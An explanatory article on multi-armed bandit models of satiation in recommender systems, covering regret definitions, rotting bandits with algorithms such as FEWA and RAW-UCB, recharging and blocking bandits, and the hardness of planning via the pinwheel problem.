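# Satiation, rotting and recharging bandits: machine-learning models of preferences that change with exposure

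## Bandit problems and the assumption of fixed preferences

Rotting, recharging and rebounding bandits are mathematical models of a system that repeatedly chooses for the same person, where each choice changes the value of later ones. In the usual example, music streaming, a listener likes a new song a great deal, enjoys it much less by the tenth play that day, and is glad to hear it again after a week without it. Psychologists call this satiation, a drop in enjoyment that comes from recent exposure and fades with rest. Recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, films, news and products, seldom allow for it. According to Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, the usual algorithms treat the listener's taste on the tenth play as the same as her taste on the first.

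Much of the theory behind such systems starts from the multi-armed bandit problem, and the assumption of fixed preferences is part of its definition.

### Arms, rounds and regret

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and can find the best one only by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard version. There are $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds, where $T$ is called the horizon. In each round, an algorithm called the learner pulls one arm and receives a reward, a number that varies randomly around that arm's average. On a news website, the arms might be headlines, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For the music service, the arms are songs and the reward is a measure of the listener's response, such as a rating or the minutes she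 listened. Such signals are called engagement.

The learner does not know the arms' average rewards, and each round reveals only the reward of the arm it pulled. It therefore has to explore, by trying arms to estimate their averages, and exploit, by pulling the arm that looks best so far. A learner that exploits too early can get stuck on a worse arm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two arms. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.75. Suppose the learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its single trial, and the learner never pulls it again.

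Regret measures the damage. In the basic problem it is the difference between what the best single arm would have earned on average over all $T$ rounds and what the learner's own choices earned:

$$\text{Regret}_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm the learner pulled in round $t$. The learner that got stuck above loses 0.25 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

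Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods are the classic approach to bandit problems. For each arm, the learner keeps the average reward so far and adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks with each pull of that arm. In each round, it pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm can have the highest total only if it is good or the learner knows little about it. In the second case, pulling the arm shrinks its margin, so the learner does not keep choosing a poor arm for long.

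The standard result is that regret grows on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Foster and Rakhlin prove this for UCB up to a logarithmic factor and show that no algorithm can achieve a lower order on every problem. When one arm is clearly best, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Leaving constants aside, $\sqrt{T}$ means a total loss of about 1,000 over a million rounds. A cruder method, which explores at random at first and then always plays the arm that did best, has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 over the same number of rounds.

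This reasoning assumes that the arm's average stays fixed. If the average changes, the margin shrinks around an outdated number. A fixed average was a reasonable assumption for many of the theory's early problems. Medical trials were the original application, and in Slivkins's example of a shop setting prices, each customer buys or doesn't and then leaves for good. Each round involves a new person, so nobody stays long enough to tire of anything. A playlist has the same listener in every round, and people's ratings do change with what they have just seen, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found with crowdworkers and comic strips in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*.

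### Regret when pulls change later rewards

When past pulls affect reward, the best single arm can be a poor target. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delay-Dependent Payoffs*, show this with two arms, which we can think of as songs. Song A is worth 1 to a listener who has not just heard it and 0.5 when repeated immediately. Song B is worth 0.4 and 0.2 in the same conditions. (Their example allows any fresh value for B just under 0.5; we use 0.4 to simplify the arithmetic.) After the first play, repeating A earns 0.5 a round and repeating B earns 0.2. Alternating them earns 1 and 0.4, an average of 0.7.

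The best fixed arm is A, so a service that plays A all day has no regret by the formula above, although it gets 0.2 less reward per round than it would by alternating A and B. A UCB learner would also end up playing A most of the time. It would occasionally try B, which gives A a rest, and the next play of A would give a reward of 1. But the learner keeps only one average per song, so it would treat the gain from resting A as evidence that A is good.

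Another problem is which history the comparison uses. The common definition of regret for rewards that depend on the past keeps the learner's actual history and changes only the current pull. Under this definition, playing A all day still has zero regret, but the alternating playlist's regret grows by 0.1 every second round, because each time B earns 0.4, playing A again would have earned 0.5. This definition therefore ranks the better playlist below the worse one.

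*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) explains why the usual definition of regret fails when the environment reacts to the learner's choices. That definition scores an alternative sequence of pulls using rewards the environment produced in response to the learner's actual pulls. An algorithm could even lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad. The paper proposes policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what another sequence would have earned had the learner played it from the start.

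Policy regret specifies whose history determines the rewards, but not which sequences to compare with. If the comparison includes only single arms repeated forever, playing A all day still has zero regret. Work on changing rewards therefore needs a richer benchmark, ideally the best sequence of pulls, or the best policy (a rule for picking the next arm given everything so far). For instance, Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, measure regret against the best way of dividing the pulls among the arms. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi use a weaker benchmark, the best policy that cycles through the top few arms, because the best policy overall is too hard to compute.

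A regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ means little unless one knows the benchmark. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi achieve that order against their best cycle, but they guarantee only that this cycle earns some constant fraction of the best possible reward. If the cycle falls short of the best possible reward, it loses the same amount in every round.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee slow-growing policy regret when the environment's memory is unlimited, even compared with repeating a single arm. In their example, the first pull decides all later losses, so a learner that chooses wrongly can never recover, and it has no way of knowing the right choice in advance. If the memory covers only a limited number of rounds, ordinary bandit algorithms can still achieve this, provided that they hold each choice for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average. A useful model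 therefore has to restrict how past choices affect later losses.

### Rested and restless arms, planning and learning

One old way to restrict how rewards change is to specify when an arm may change. Tekin and Liu (2011), in *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits*, define a rested arm as one that changes only when the learner pulls it, and a restless arm as one that can also change while the learner pulls other arms. The distinction makes no difference when rewards are fixed, since an arm then gives the same average reward whenever the learner pulls it. When rewards change, time away from a restless arm can affect the reward from the next pull.

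Rewards can also change independently of what the learner does. *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits* (Ortner, Ryabko and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of radio channels that other people occupy. If two channels nearly always flip between free and busy from one moment to the next, a device that stays on either one finds it free half the time. A device that changes channel after each success and stays put after each failure does better, and while the channels are out of step it finds a free one every time, so the best fixed arm is again too weak a benchmark.

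Papers differ on whether models of satiation count as restless bandits. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi call their arms neither rested nor restless, because they reserve "restless" for arms that change regardless of the learner's choices. *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (Foussoul, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more broadly and treats arms that recover with time as a special case of restless ones. The broader sense suits boredom better, because boredom builds up with plays and fades without them.

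Changing rewards also make planning a separate problem from learning. Planning means finding the best sequence of pulls when the reward functions are known, while learning means doing so while also estimating those functions from noisy rewards. In the basic bandit, planning is trivial (pull the best arm every time), so all the difficulty lies in learning. When rewards depend on the past, planning can be very hard by itself. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi prove that finding the best policy for their model is NP-hard even when every parameter is known, so computer scientists expect no fast method that works in all cases.

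The greedy policy always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward in the current round. It is given the true expected rewards, unlike the learner that got stuck after one unlucky trial. In the two-song example, it plays A forever because 0.5 is higher than 0.4 in every round, so it never collects the reward of 1 that a rested A would give.

A greedy policy can also fail because it doesn't gather information. In another example from Ortner and colleagues, one arm alternates between long good and bad spells, while a second arm is a fair coin. Just after a bad result, the first arm's expected reward is below one half, and it then rises towards one half without reaching it. The greedy policy therefore never returns to that arm. The best policy tries it again after a while, giving up a little expected reward, because a good result would mean that a good spell is under way.

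### Four ways the past can matter

The models of changing preferences differ mainly in what they let the reward depend on.

| The reward depends on | Everyday example | What rest does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of past pulls | Another lesson on a topic the student has already mastered | Nothing | Rotting bandit |
| The time since the last pull | A favourite restaurant, one day or one month after the last visit | Restores the reward | Recharging bandit |
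| A hidden level that builds up with exposure and decays | A song that played ten times today, against one that played once | Restores the reward, more slowly after heavy exposure | Rebounding bandit |
| A change in tastes | A listener who comes to prefer jazz after months of jazz playlists | May not bring the old taste back | Preference shift |

Recharging models and models with a hidden satiation level differ in how they treat repeated plays. In *Recharging Bandits*, the expected payout rises with the time since the last play, and each further round of rest adds no more than the one before. Only the last play counts, so ten plays in a row leave the expected payout at the same level as one play would. In a model with a hidden satiation level, the effects of all ten plays accumulate. Foussoul and colleagues study a hybrid in which the reward falls over consecutive plays and rises over consecutive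 rounds of rest.

A change in tastes is the hardest of these to fit into a bandit. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026) come close in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*. In their model, each recommendation shifts a hidden state, which can stand for the user's preferences, and the reward depends on how well the next recommendation suits that state. One choice can therefore change the value of many others. For example, repeatedly recommending jazz might raise the reward from blues and lower the reward from pop. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the best sequence fixed in advance, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for the earlier method for the same model. However, they assume that the influence of each recommendation fades at a steady rate. When the recommendations stop, the listener drifts back to her original preferences, apart from random noise,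 so the model is closer to a rich form of satiation than to a lasting change in taste.

For each kind of dependence, one can ask which sequence of pulls is optimal and whether a system that plans around the dependence would stop exploiting the ways people adapt. Answering the first question does not settle the second. A service that knows how fast boredom fades can wait long enough before repeating a song. It can also work out how soon an irritating advertisement will get a click again or, if its recommendations shift tastes, steer the listener towards whatever is cheapest to supply. The mathematics is the same in each case, because the reward is whatever the designer decided to measure. That is usually engagement, which may or may not track an outcome's reflective value, meaning how good the listener herself would judge it on reflection.

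## Rotting bandits: rewards that fall with each use

The simplest way for past choices to matter is for each use of an item to take away some of its value for good. A rotting bandit is a bandit problem in which rewards change only in this way. Let $\mu_i(n)$ be the average reward of arm $i$ once the learner has pulled it $n$ times. In a rotting bandit,

$$\mu_i(n+1) \le \mu_i(n)$$

for every arm and every $n$. The fall can be gradual or sudden, and some arms may not fall at all. The arms are rested, and time away from an arm restores nothing. In each round, the learner sees the current average of the arm it pulled plus random noise of typical size $\sigma$.

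The name comes from *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017), whose examples were an advertisement that loses its effect on a person with each showing and a crowdsourcing worker who gets bored. *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) had already solved the version without noise. Its example was people who transcribe licence plates from photographs, who do the job well from the start and then lose interest.

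### Why the greedy policy is the best plan

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1.0 on its first pull and then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, while arm B always gives 0.5. There are six rounds and no noise. The table shows the reward that the greedy policy collects, alongside that of a learner that starts with no information about the rewards and follows a rule explained below.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
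|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | A 1.0 | A 0.8 | A 0.6 | B 0.5 | B 0.5 | B 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Learner using each arm's last reward | A 1.0 | B 0.5 | A 0.8 | A 0.6 | A 0.4 | B 0.5 | 3.8 |
| A only | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

No policy can earn more than 3.9. An arm's reward doesn't depend on the date, so the total depends only on how many times the policy pulls each arm. The policy must take each arm's rewards in order, but an arm's best rewards come first. The greedy policy therefore collects the six largest values available, which are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and three of the 0.5s.

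Heidari and colleagues prove the general result by induction. They start with any optimal plan and the arm that the greedy policy would pull first. If the plan never uses that arm, replacing the plan's last pull with a pull of that arm can't lower the total reward. Once the plan includes the arm, moving its first pull to the front doesn't change the total. The plan then starts as the greedy policy does, and the same argument applies to the remaining rounds.

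In the two-song example of the previous section, the greedy policy lost because resting song A would have made it more valuable. In a rotting bandit, resting an arm neither raises nor lowers its reward. Greedy play also fails when rewards rise with use. Heidari and colleagues give an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives $i/T$ on its $i$-th pull. Over $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, the greedy policy collects 100, because the improving arm starts at 0.001 and the policy never pulls it. Pulling the improving arm every time would collect about 500.

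In the six-round example, the best single arm earns 0.9 less than the best plan. The regret bounds below for a fixed set of arms therefore compare the learner with the best plan.

### Learning from exact rewards

A learner that doesn't know the reward functions can't see an arm's next reward, only its last one. Heidari and colleagues propose pulling each arm once and then always pulling the arm whose most recent reward was highest. In the table, this learner makes one mistake that the greedy policy avoids. It pulls A a fourth time because A's last reward was 0.6, and gets 0.4. It then switches to B, and its regret is 0.1.

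In general, the learner's information about each arm is one pull out of date, so it pulls each arm at most one time too many. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most the number of arms $K$, however long the problem lasts.

No learner can do much better. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, while each of the others gives 1 on its first pull and 0 ever after. The learner can identify the good arm only by pulling arms a second time, and on average it wastes about $K/2$ pulls before finding it.

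These results assume that rewards are observed exactly. If each observed reward can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $\varepsilon$ each round, so the possible loss grows in proportion to $T$. Heidari and colleagues left the case of random noise open.

### Old rewards mislead and recent ones are few

In an ordinary bandit, a learner reduces noise by averaging all the rewards it has seen from an arm. In a rotting bandit, older rewards were drawn when the arm's mean reward was higher, so the full average overstates its present value. Recent rewards are more relevant, but there are few of them, and an average of $h$ noisy rewards is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{h}$.

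One simulation by Levine and colleagues shows how poor a guide the full average can be. It runs for 30,000 rounds with two arms. The first arm's average reward is always 0.5, while the second's is 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 afterwards. The best plan is to pull the second arm 7,500 times and the first arm in the remaining rounds. But a learner that always pulled the arm with the higher full average would never leave the second arm, because even after 30,000 pulls its average would still be 0.55.

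Using only the latest few rewards causes the opposite problem. The noise in this simulation has a typical size of about 0.45, so an average of the last 25 rewards is off by about 0.09. That is nearly as large as the 0.1 gap, between 0.5 and 0.4, that the learner has to detect.

The algorithm that Levine and colleagues propose, sliding-window averaging, uses a compromise:

1. Choose a window length $M$.
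2. Pull every arm $M$ times, in turn.
3. From then on, pull the arm with the highest average over its last $M$ rewards.

In the simulation, their formula gives a window of about 400 pulls if the learner knows the horizon. After the second arm drops to 0.4, its windowed average falls below 0.5 within about 330 pulls. Each of those pulls loses 0.1, or about 33 in total. A learner that stayed on the arm to the end would lose 2,250.

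The choice of $M$ balances two costs. A longer window is slower to reveal a fall, and the learner may waste about $M$ pulls on each of the $K$ arms. A shorter window is noisier, and the learner may lose about $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ in every round by confusing arms of similar value. The total is roughly

$$KM + \frac{\sigma T}{\sqrt{M}},$$

which is smallest when $M$ is of order $(\sigma T/K)^{2/3}$. The regret is then of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that average rewards are positive and never rise. The formula for $M$ uses $\sigma$ and $T$. If the horizon is unknown, the learner can restart with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and so on, at the cost of a constant factor.

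In this simulation, the sliding-window method had lower regret than three standard algorithms in all 100 runs. Two of them were designed for changing rewards and gradually forget old data.

A learner can do much better if it knows what kind of decay to expect. Levine and colleagues consider arms that each follow one of a known list of decay curves. The learner compares the total reward it has received from an arm with the total that each curve predicts, and assumes the closest curve is the true one. Once it has identified the curves, it can plan almost as well as the greedy policy. If every arm decays to zero and the curves are different enough, regret shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. If each arm also has an unknown constant part, regret grows with the logarithm of $T$. These guarantees fail if the true curve isn't on the list.

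### Adaptive windows: FEWA and RAW-UCB

The $T^{2/3}$ rate suggested that rotting makes learning harder, since the best rate for ordinary bandits is $\sqrt{T}$. In 2019 Seznec and colleagues showed that it does not. Their algorithm, FEWA (filtering on expanding window average), uses many windows instead of one. In each round it works as follows:

1. Start with all the arms and a window of one reward.
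2. Average each remaining arm's rewards over the window.
3. Drop any arm whose average is below the best one by more than twice a margin for noise. The margin shrinks as the window grows, in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt{h}$.
4. Lengthen the window by one reward and repeat, until the window covers the whole record of one of the remaining arms. Pull that arm.

An arm whose rewards have dropped sharply fails the test at a short window, before the window is long enough to include the good early rewards that would mask the drop. If an arm is only slightly worse than the best, it passes at short windows because the margins there are wide, then fails at a longer one.

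FEWA works because rewards never rise, so an arm's average over any past window is at least as high as its next reward, apart from noise. Old data can therefore make the currently best arm look better than it is, but not worse, and the margins cover the noise. So with high probability, the filter never removes all the good arms. For any arm that FEWA pulls, the average of its last $h$ rewards is at most four margins below the best reward currently available.

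This also gives the regret bound. Suppose that the learner has pulled some arm $h$ times more than the best plan would. Those pulls each lost about $\sigma/\sqrt{h}$ on average, or $\sigma\sqrt{h}$ in total. Adding this up over $K$ arms that share at most $T$ extra pulls gives at most $\sigma\sqrt{KT}$. With the constants that Seznec and colleagues prove, the expected regret is at most

$$13\sigma\left(\sqrt{KT}+K\right)\sqrt{\log T} + 2KL,$$

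where $L$ is the largest amount by which one pull can lower an arm's average. Starting values must lie between 0 and $L$. The algorithm needs to know $\sigma$ but not $T$, $L$ or the shape of the decay. The first term is the price of noise and the second is the price of rotting. Without noise only the second remains, and it has the same form as the result of Heidari and colleagues. Ordinary bandits are rotting bandits in which nothing falls, so no algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case.

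In simulations with 10,000 rounds, no single setting of the sliding-window method worked well for both small and large drops, while FEWA was much less sensitive. However, the FEWA runs used far narrower margins than the proof requires. FEWA was also slow because it recomputes many averages. In a test with ten arms, it took 2,271 seconds. A version that only uses windows of doubling length took 7 seconds but had 22% more regret.

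The successor to FEWA is simpler. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, introduced RAW-UCB, which stands for rotting adaptive window upper confidence bound. It gives each arm a score:

$$\min_{h \le n_i}\left(\hat\mu_i^h + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\log t}{h}}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm $i$, $\hat\mu_i^h$ is the average of the arm's last $h$ rewards, $t$ is the current round and $\alpha$ controls the width of the margin. In each round, the learner pulls the arm with the highest score. Suppose an arm's last 100 rewards average 0.9 with a margin of 0.1, and its last 25 average 0.5 with a margin of 0.2. The longer window implies that the next reward is probably at most 1.0, and the shorter one implies that it is probably at most 0.7. Both bounds are valid because the arm can't have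 improved, so the learner can use the lower one.

RAW-UCB has the same order of regret as FEWA, but it keeps the chosen arm within two margins of the best, compared with four for FEWA. When the arms differ clearly, this makes the main term of its regret bound a quarter of FEWA's.

The same algorithm works for restless arms, whose rewards fall with time whatever the learner does. If the average rewards stay constant within each of $\Upsilon$ periods, its regret is of order $\sqrt{\Upsilon KT}$. If they drift by at most $V$ in total, it is of order $(VKT^2)^{1/3}$. Both rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors, and the learner doesn't need to know $\Upsilon$, $V$ or whether the arms are rested or restless. The algorithm does rely on average rewards never rising, because otherwise the learner would have to keep going back to poor arms in case they had improved.

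Seznec and colleagues also tested RAW-UCB on clicks by 45 million users on Yahoo news articles over ten days in May 2009. They estimated each article's click rate between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., when click rates tended to fall, and ran the algorithms on the resulting curves. RAW-UCB had the most consistent results. But the click rates probably fell because people read less news at night, so the experiment supports the restless case and provides no evidence about boredom.

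### When some arms wear out and others go stale

A real catalogue probably contains both arms that lose value with use, such as jokes, and arms that lose value over time whether or not anyone uses them, such as news stories. Seznec and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee slow-growing regret when both kinds are present, even without noise.

Their proof uses two arms. The restless arm, which we can think of as the news story, pays 0.5 during the first half of the rounds and 0 afterwards. The rested arm, the joke, pays 1 at first, and there are two possibilities for what happens next:

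- **The joke lasts.** It pays 1 forever. The best plan is to tell it in every round, which earns $T$.
- **The joke wears out.** It pays 1 for $T/2$ pulls and then 0. The best plan is to show the news story while it is still worth something and save the joke for the second half. This earns $T/4 + T/2 = 3T/4$.

The greedy policy tells the joke first in both cases. If the joke wears out, the greedy policy earns only $T/2$, because the news story is worthless by then. That is $T/4$ less than the best policy earns, even though the greedy policy is always given the current rewards.

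A learner can't tell which case it is in during the first half, because both produce exactly the same rewards. In that half, each round it spends on the news story loses 0.5 if the joke lasts, and each round it spends on the joke loses 0.5 if the joke wears out. With 1,000 rounds, its best option is to split the first 500 equally between the two, which loses 125 in either case. In general, every learner loses at least about $T/8$ in one of the two cases.

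The problem is hard because the order of pulls matters again. The learner would need to know how the joke will hold up, and it can't tell that from the joke's past rewards. Someone who knew from other evidence how quickly jokes wear out could choose the right plan.

Using one item can also wear out others. Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024) model this in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* by linking arms, so that pulling one lowers its own reward and the rewards of all the arms linked to it. The arms are rested if there are no links, and restless if every arm is linked to every other, because every pull then changes all of them. If the arms form separate groups, such as songs by the same artist, there is a simple formula for the best plan, and RAW-UCB has strong guarantees without knowing the groups. For arbitrary links, finding the best plan is NP-hard even when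 the learner knows everything, and no learner can guarantee slow-growing regret.

A related approach describes each action by its features, so that past actions can lower or raise the rewards of similar ones. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) argues that regret can grow more slowly than $T^{3/4}$, the best earlier rate for a model of this kind.

### An endless supply of fresh items

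All the bounds so far assume that the learner can try every arm, but a video service has far more items than it could ever show one person. In *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022) study the extreme case of infinitely many arms. Each arm's average reward starts at a random number between 0 and 1 and falls by at most $\rho$ with each pull. Since there is always an unused arm with an average close to 1, they measure regret against a reward of 1 in every round.

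Their learner keeps pulling one arm as long as an upper confidence bound on its reward stays above a threshold $1-\delta$. When the bound falls below the threshold, the learner permanently discards the arm and picks a new one at random.

The threshold again balances two losses. A learner using a good arm loses about $\delta$ per round. When the arm wears out, the learner has to try about $1/\delta$ new ones to find another good one, and it loses a roughly constant amount on each. A good arm lasts about $\delta/\rho$ pulls, so searching adds a loss of about $\rho/\delta^2$ per round. The two losses are equal when $\delta = \rho^{1/3}$. For example, if each pull lowers the reward by 0.001, the threshold is 0.9, a good arm lasts about 100 pulls, and finding the next one takes about ten tries.

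The resulting regret is of order $\rho^{1/3}T$ or $\sqrt{T}$, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better. Over a million rounds, rotting raises this rate if each pull can lower the reward by more than about a billionth. Achieving this rate requires knowing $\rho$. When $\rho$ is unknown, their second algorithm has regret of order $\rho^{1/3}T$ or $T^{3/4}$, whichever is larger.

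*An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2024), by the same group, limits the total amount of rotting, $V_T$, instead of the amount per pull. Its algorithm uses adaptive windows like those of RAW-UCB. When starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the regret is of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ or $\sqrt{T}$, whichever is larger. The algorithm still needs $V_T$ to set its threshold.

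Rotting adds almost nothing to regret when the set of arms is fixed but can add a great deal when there are infinitely many, largely because the benchmark is different. If there are only ten songs, even the best plan has to play worn-out ones, so a learner can have low regret while the listener enjoys the music less and less. If the catalogue is endless, the learner is compared with a plan that plays a perfect, fresh song every time.

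### What the model fits

The rotting model suits things that lose value with use. A joke is less funny once the listener knows the punchline, and an advertisement for something a person buys only once is no longer needed after the purchase.

The rotting model is a worse fit for several of the examples that motivated it. Someone bored of transcribing licence plates may no longer be bored the next morning, and a listener tired of a genre may want it back in a month. Levine and colleagues cite evidence that clicks on articles fall with repeated exposure, but this doesn't show that the loss is permanent, because the reward from an item that recovers also falls during heavy use. Testing whether spacing matters would distinguish the two cases, because in a rotting bandit ten plays of a song in one afternoon are worth exactly as much as ten plays over a year.

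FEWA and RAW-UCB are efficient because they assume that an arm's reward never rises, which lets them neglect an arm that looks poor. If items do recover, this assumption becomes a weakness. A song the listener was sick of in March would stay off her playlist in June for as long as the other songs seemed better, and the learner wouldn't collect the data showing that she would enjoy it again.

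## Recharging bandits: rewards that recover with rest

Unlike rotting bandits, recharging bandits can represent a song that a listener is sick of in March and glad to hear in June. Kleinberg and Immorlica introduced the model in 2018. The expected reward of an arm depends only on its delay $\tau$, the number of rounds since the last pull. Arm $i$ has a payoff function $p_i(\tau)$, so $p_i(1)$ is the expected reward for repeating the arm immediately.

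The payoff function never falls as the delay grows, and it is concave, which means that each extra round of rest adds no more than the one before:

$$p_i(\tau+1) - p_i(\tau) \le p_i(\tau) - p_i(\tau-1), \qquad p_i(0) = 0$$

Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* that this assumption is stronger than it looks. Because the reward for an immediate repeat counts as the first increase from zero, each further round of delay can add at most that much. A song worth 0.3 when repeated immediately can be worth at most 0.6 at a delay of 2 and 0.9 at a delay of 3.

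If the learner pulls an arm every $\tau$ rounds, the arm earns $p_i(\tau)/\tau$ per round, which under concavity never rises with $\tau$. A service with a single song would therefore do best to play it nonstop. Resting a song helps only because the service can play other songs in the meantime. Concavity also favours even spacing, since two plays at delays of 4 and 4 earn at least as much as two plays at delays of 2 and 6. A good plan therefore spaces each arm's pulls as evenly as possible, but the learner can pull only one arm per round, and evenly spaced schedules for different arms can require the same round.

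### Other recovery curves

Several related models also make an arm's reward depend on the delay since its last pull, but with a differently shaped curve. *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) makes an arm unavailable for a fixed number of rounds after each pull, after which it gives its full reward again. This suits a computer that is busy with a job, or a shop that does not recommend the same book twice in a week. In the delay-dependent model of Cella and Cesa-Bianchi, the learner can repeat an arm early but loses a share of its full reward. That share depends on the delay in the same way for every arm, but each arm has its own waiting time after which the loss disappears.

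*Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) draws each arm's reward curve from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which neighbouring delays usually have similar rewards. The learner can therefore use a reward observed at a delay of 10 to help estimate the rewards at delays of 9 and 11.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021), in *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, assume only that each arm's reward is bounded, never falls with rest and, to make computation easier, recovers fully within a finite time. One of their examples is a live-stream seller who picks about 50 of 500 products for each day's session. A product sells less the day after a big promotion, so even the most popular products should skip some sessions.

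The table gives an invented curve for each model, for a song whose highest reward is 1.

| Model | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 | Delay 4 | Delay 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging (steps never grow) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocking (unavailable, then full reward) | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Delay-dependent (a shared discount until the waiting time ends) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovering (any smooth curve) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
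| Finite recovery (never falls, then levels off) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

### A worked example with blocked arms

Suppose that arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and is always available. Arms 2 and 3 each give 1, but after playing either one, the learner can't play it again until four rounds later. The cycle 2, 3, 1, 1 yields 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 every four rounds, or 0.75 a round. No plan does better, because arms 2 and 3 can each fill at most a quarter of the rounds and arm 1 gives only 0.5. The greedy policy finds this cycle by playing arm 2 or arm 3 whenever one of them is available.

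The order of pulls matters once arm 1 needs rest too. If arm 1 must rest for one round after each pull, the greedy policy plays 2, 3, 1 and has no arm available in the fourth round, so it earns 0.625 a round. The cycle 2, 1, 3, 1 still earns 0.75. Basu and colleagues use these arms to show that order matters, but their version gives arm 1 no rest period, so the order makes no difference. A second example of theirs, which raises arm 1's reward to just under 1, does support the point. The greedy policy then earns about 0.75 a round, while the best plan earns almost 1.

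A learner that doesn't know the rewards can beat the greedy policy by accident. If early mistakes lead it to play 1, 2, 1, it then repeats the cycle 1, 2, 1, 3, even though it always picks the best available arm from then on. In some of the simulations by Basu and colleagues, the learner's regret against the greedy policy became increasingly negative.

### Why planning is hard

The cycle 2, 1, 3, 1 works because arm 1 returns every two rounds, arms 2 and 3 every four, and no two arms are due in the same round. Deciding whether such a timetable exists is the pinwheel problem, which Holte and colleagues posed in 1989. Given a list of deadlines $a_1, \dots, a_m$, a scheduler must perform one task per round forever so that task $i$ appears at least once in every $a_i$ consecutive rounds.

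Deadlines of 2, 4 and 4 are possible, as the cycle shows. Deadlines of 2, 3 and n are impossible, however large n is. Fotakis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Pinwheel Scheduling is PSPACE-Complete*. Whenever the third task takes a round, the task with deadline 2 must take the rounds just before and after it, so those three rounds leave out the task with deadline 3.

The sum $1/a_1 + \dots + 1/a_m$, called the density, is the share of rounds that the tasks need. No schedule exists if the density is above 1, and Kawamura proved that one always exists if it is at most 5/6. Between these values, whether a schedule exists depends on the individual numbers.

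Kleinberg and Mishra (2026), in *NP-Hardness and a PTAS for the Pinwheel Problem*, turn a pinwheel instance of density exactly 1 into a recharging bandit by giving each arm the payoff

$$p_i(\tau) = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{a_i}\right).$$

To average a reward of 1, the learner must pull each arm only when it has fully recharged, so arm $i$ can take up at most a share $1/a_i$ of the rounds. These shares add up to 1, so the learner has to pull each arm exactly every $a_i$ rounds. An algorithm that could tell whether an average of 1 is achievable would therefore solve the pinwheel problem. With deadlines of 2, 3 and 6, an average of 1 isn't achievable. The best plan repeats arms 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and averages 17/18, because every second pull of arm 2 comes one round early.

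Before 2026, the known results on the difficulty of planning depended on the model. Without concavity, planning was known to be NP-hard. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi proved this by reduction from a maintenance problem, already known to be NP-hard, in which each machine must be serviced exactly a set number of rounds apart.

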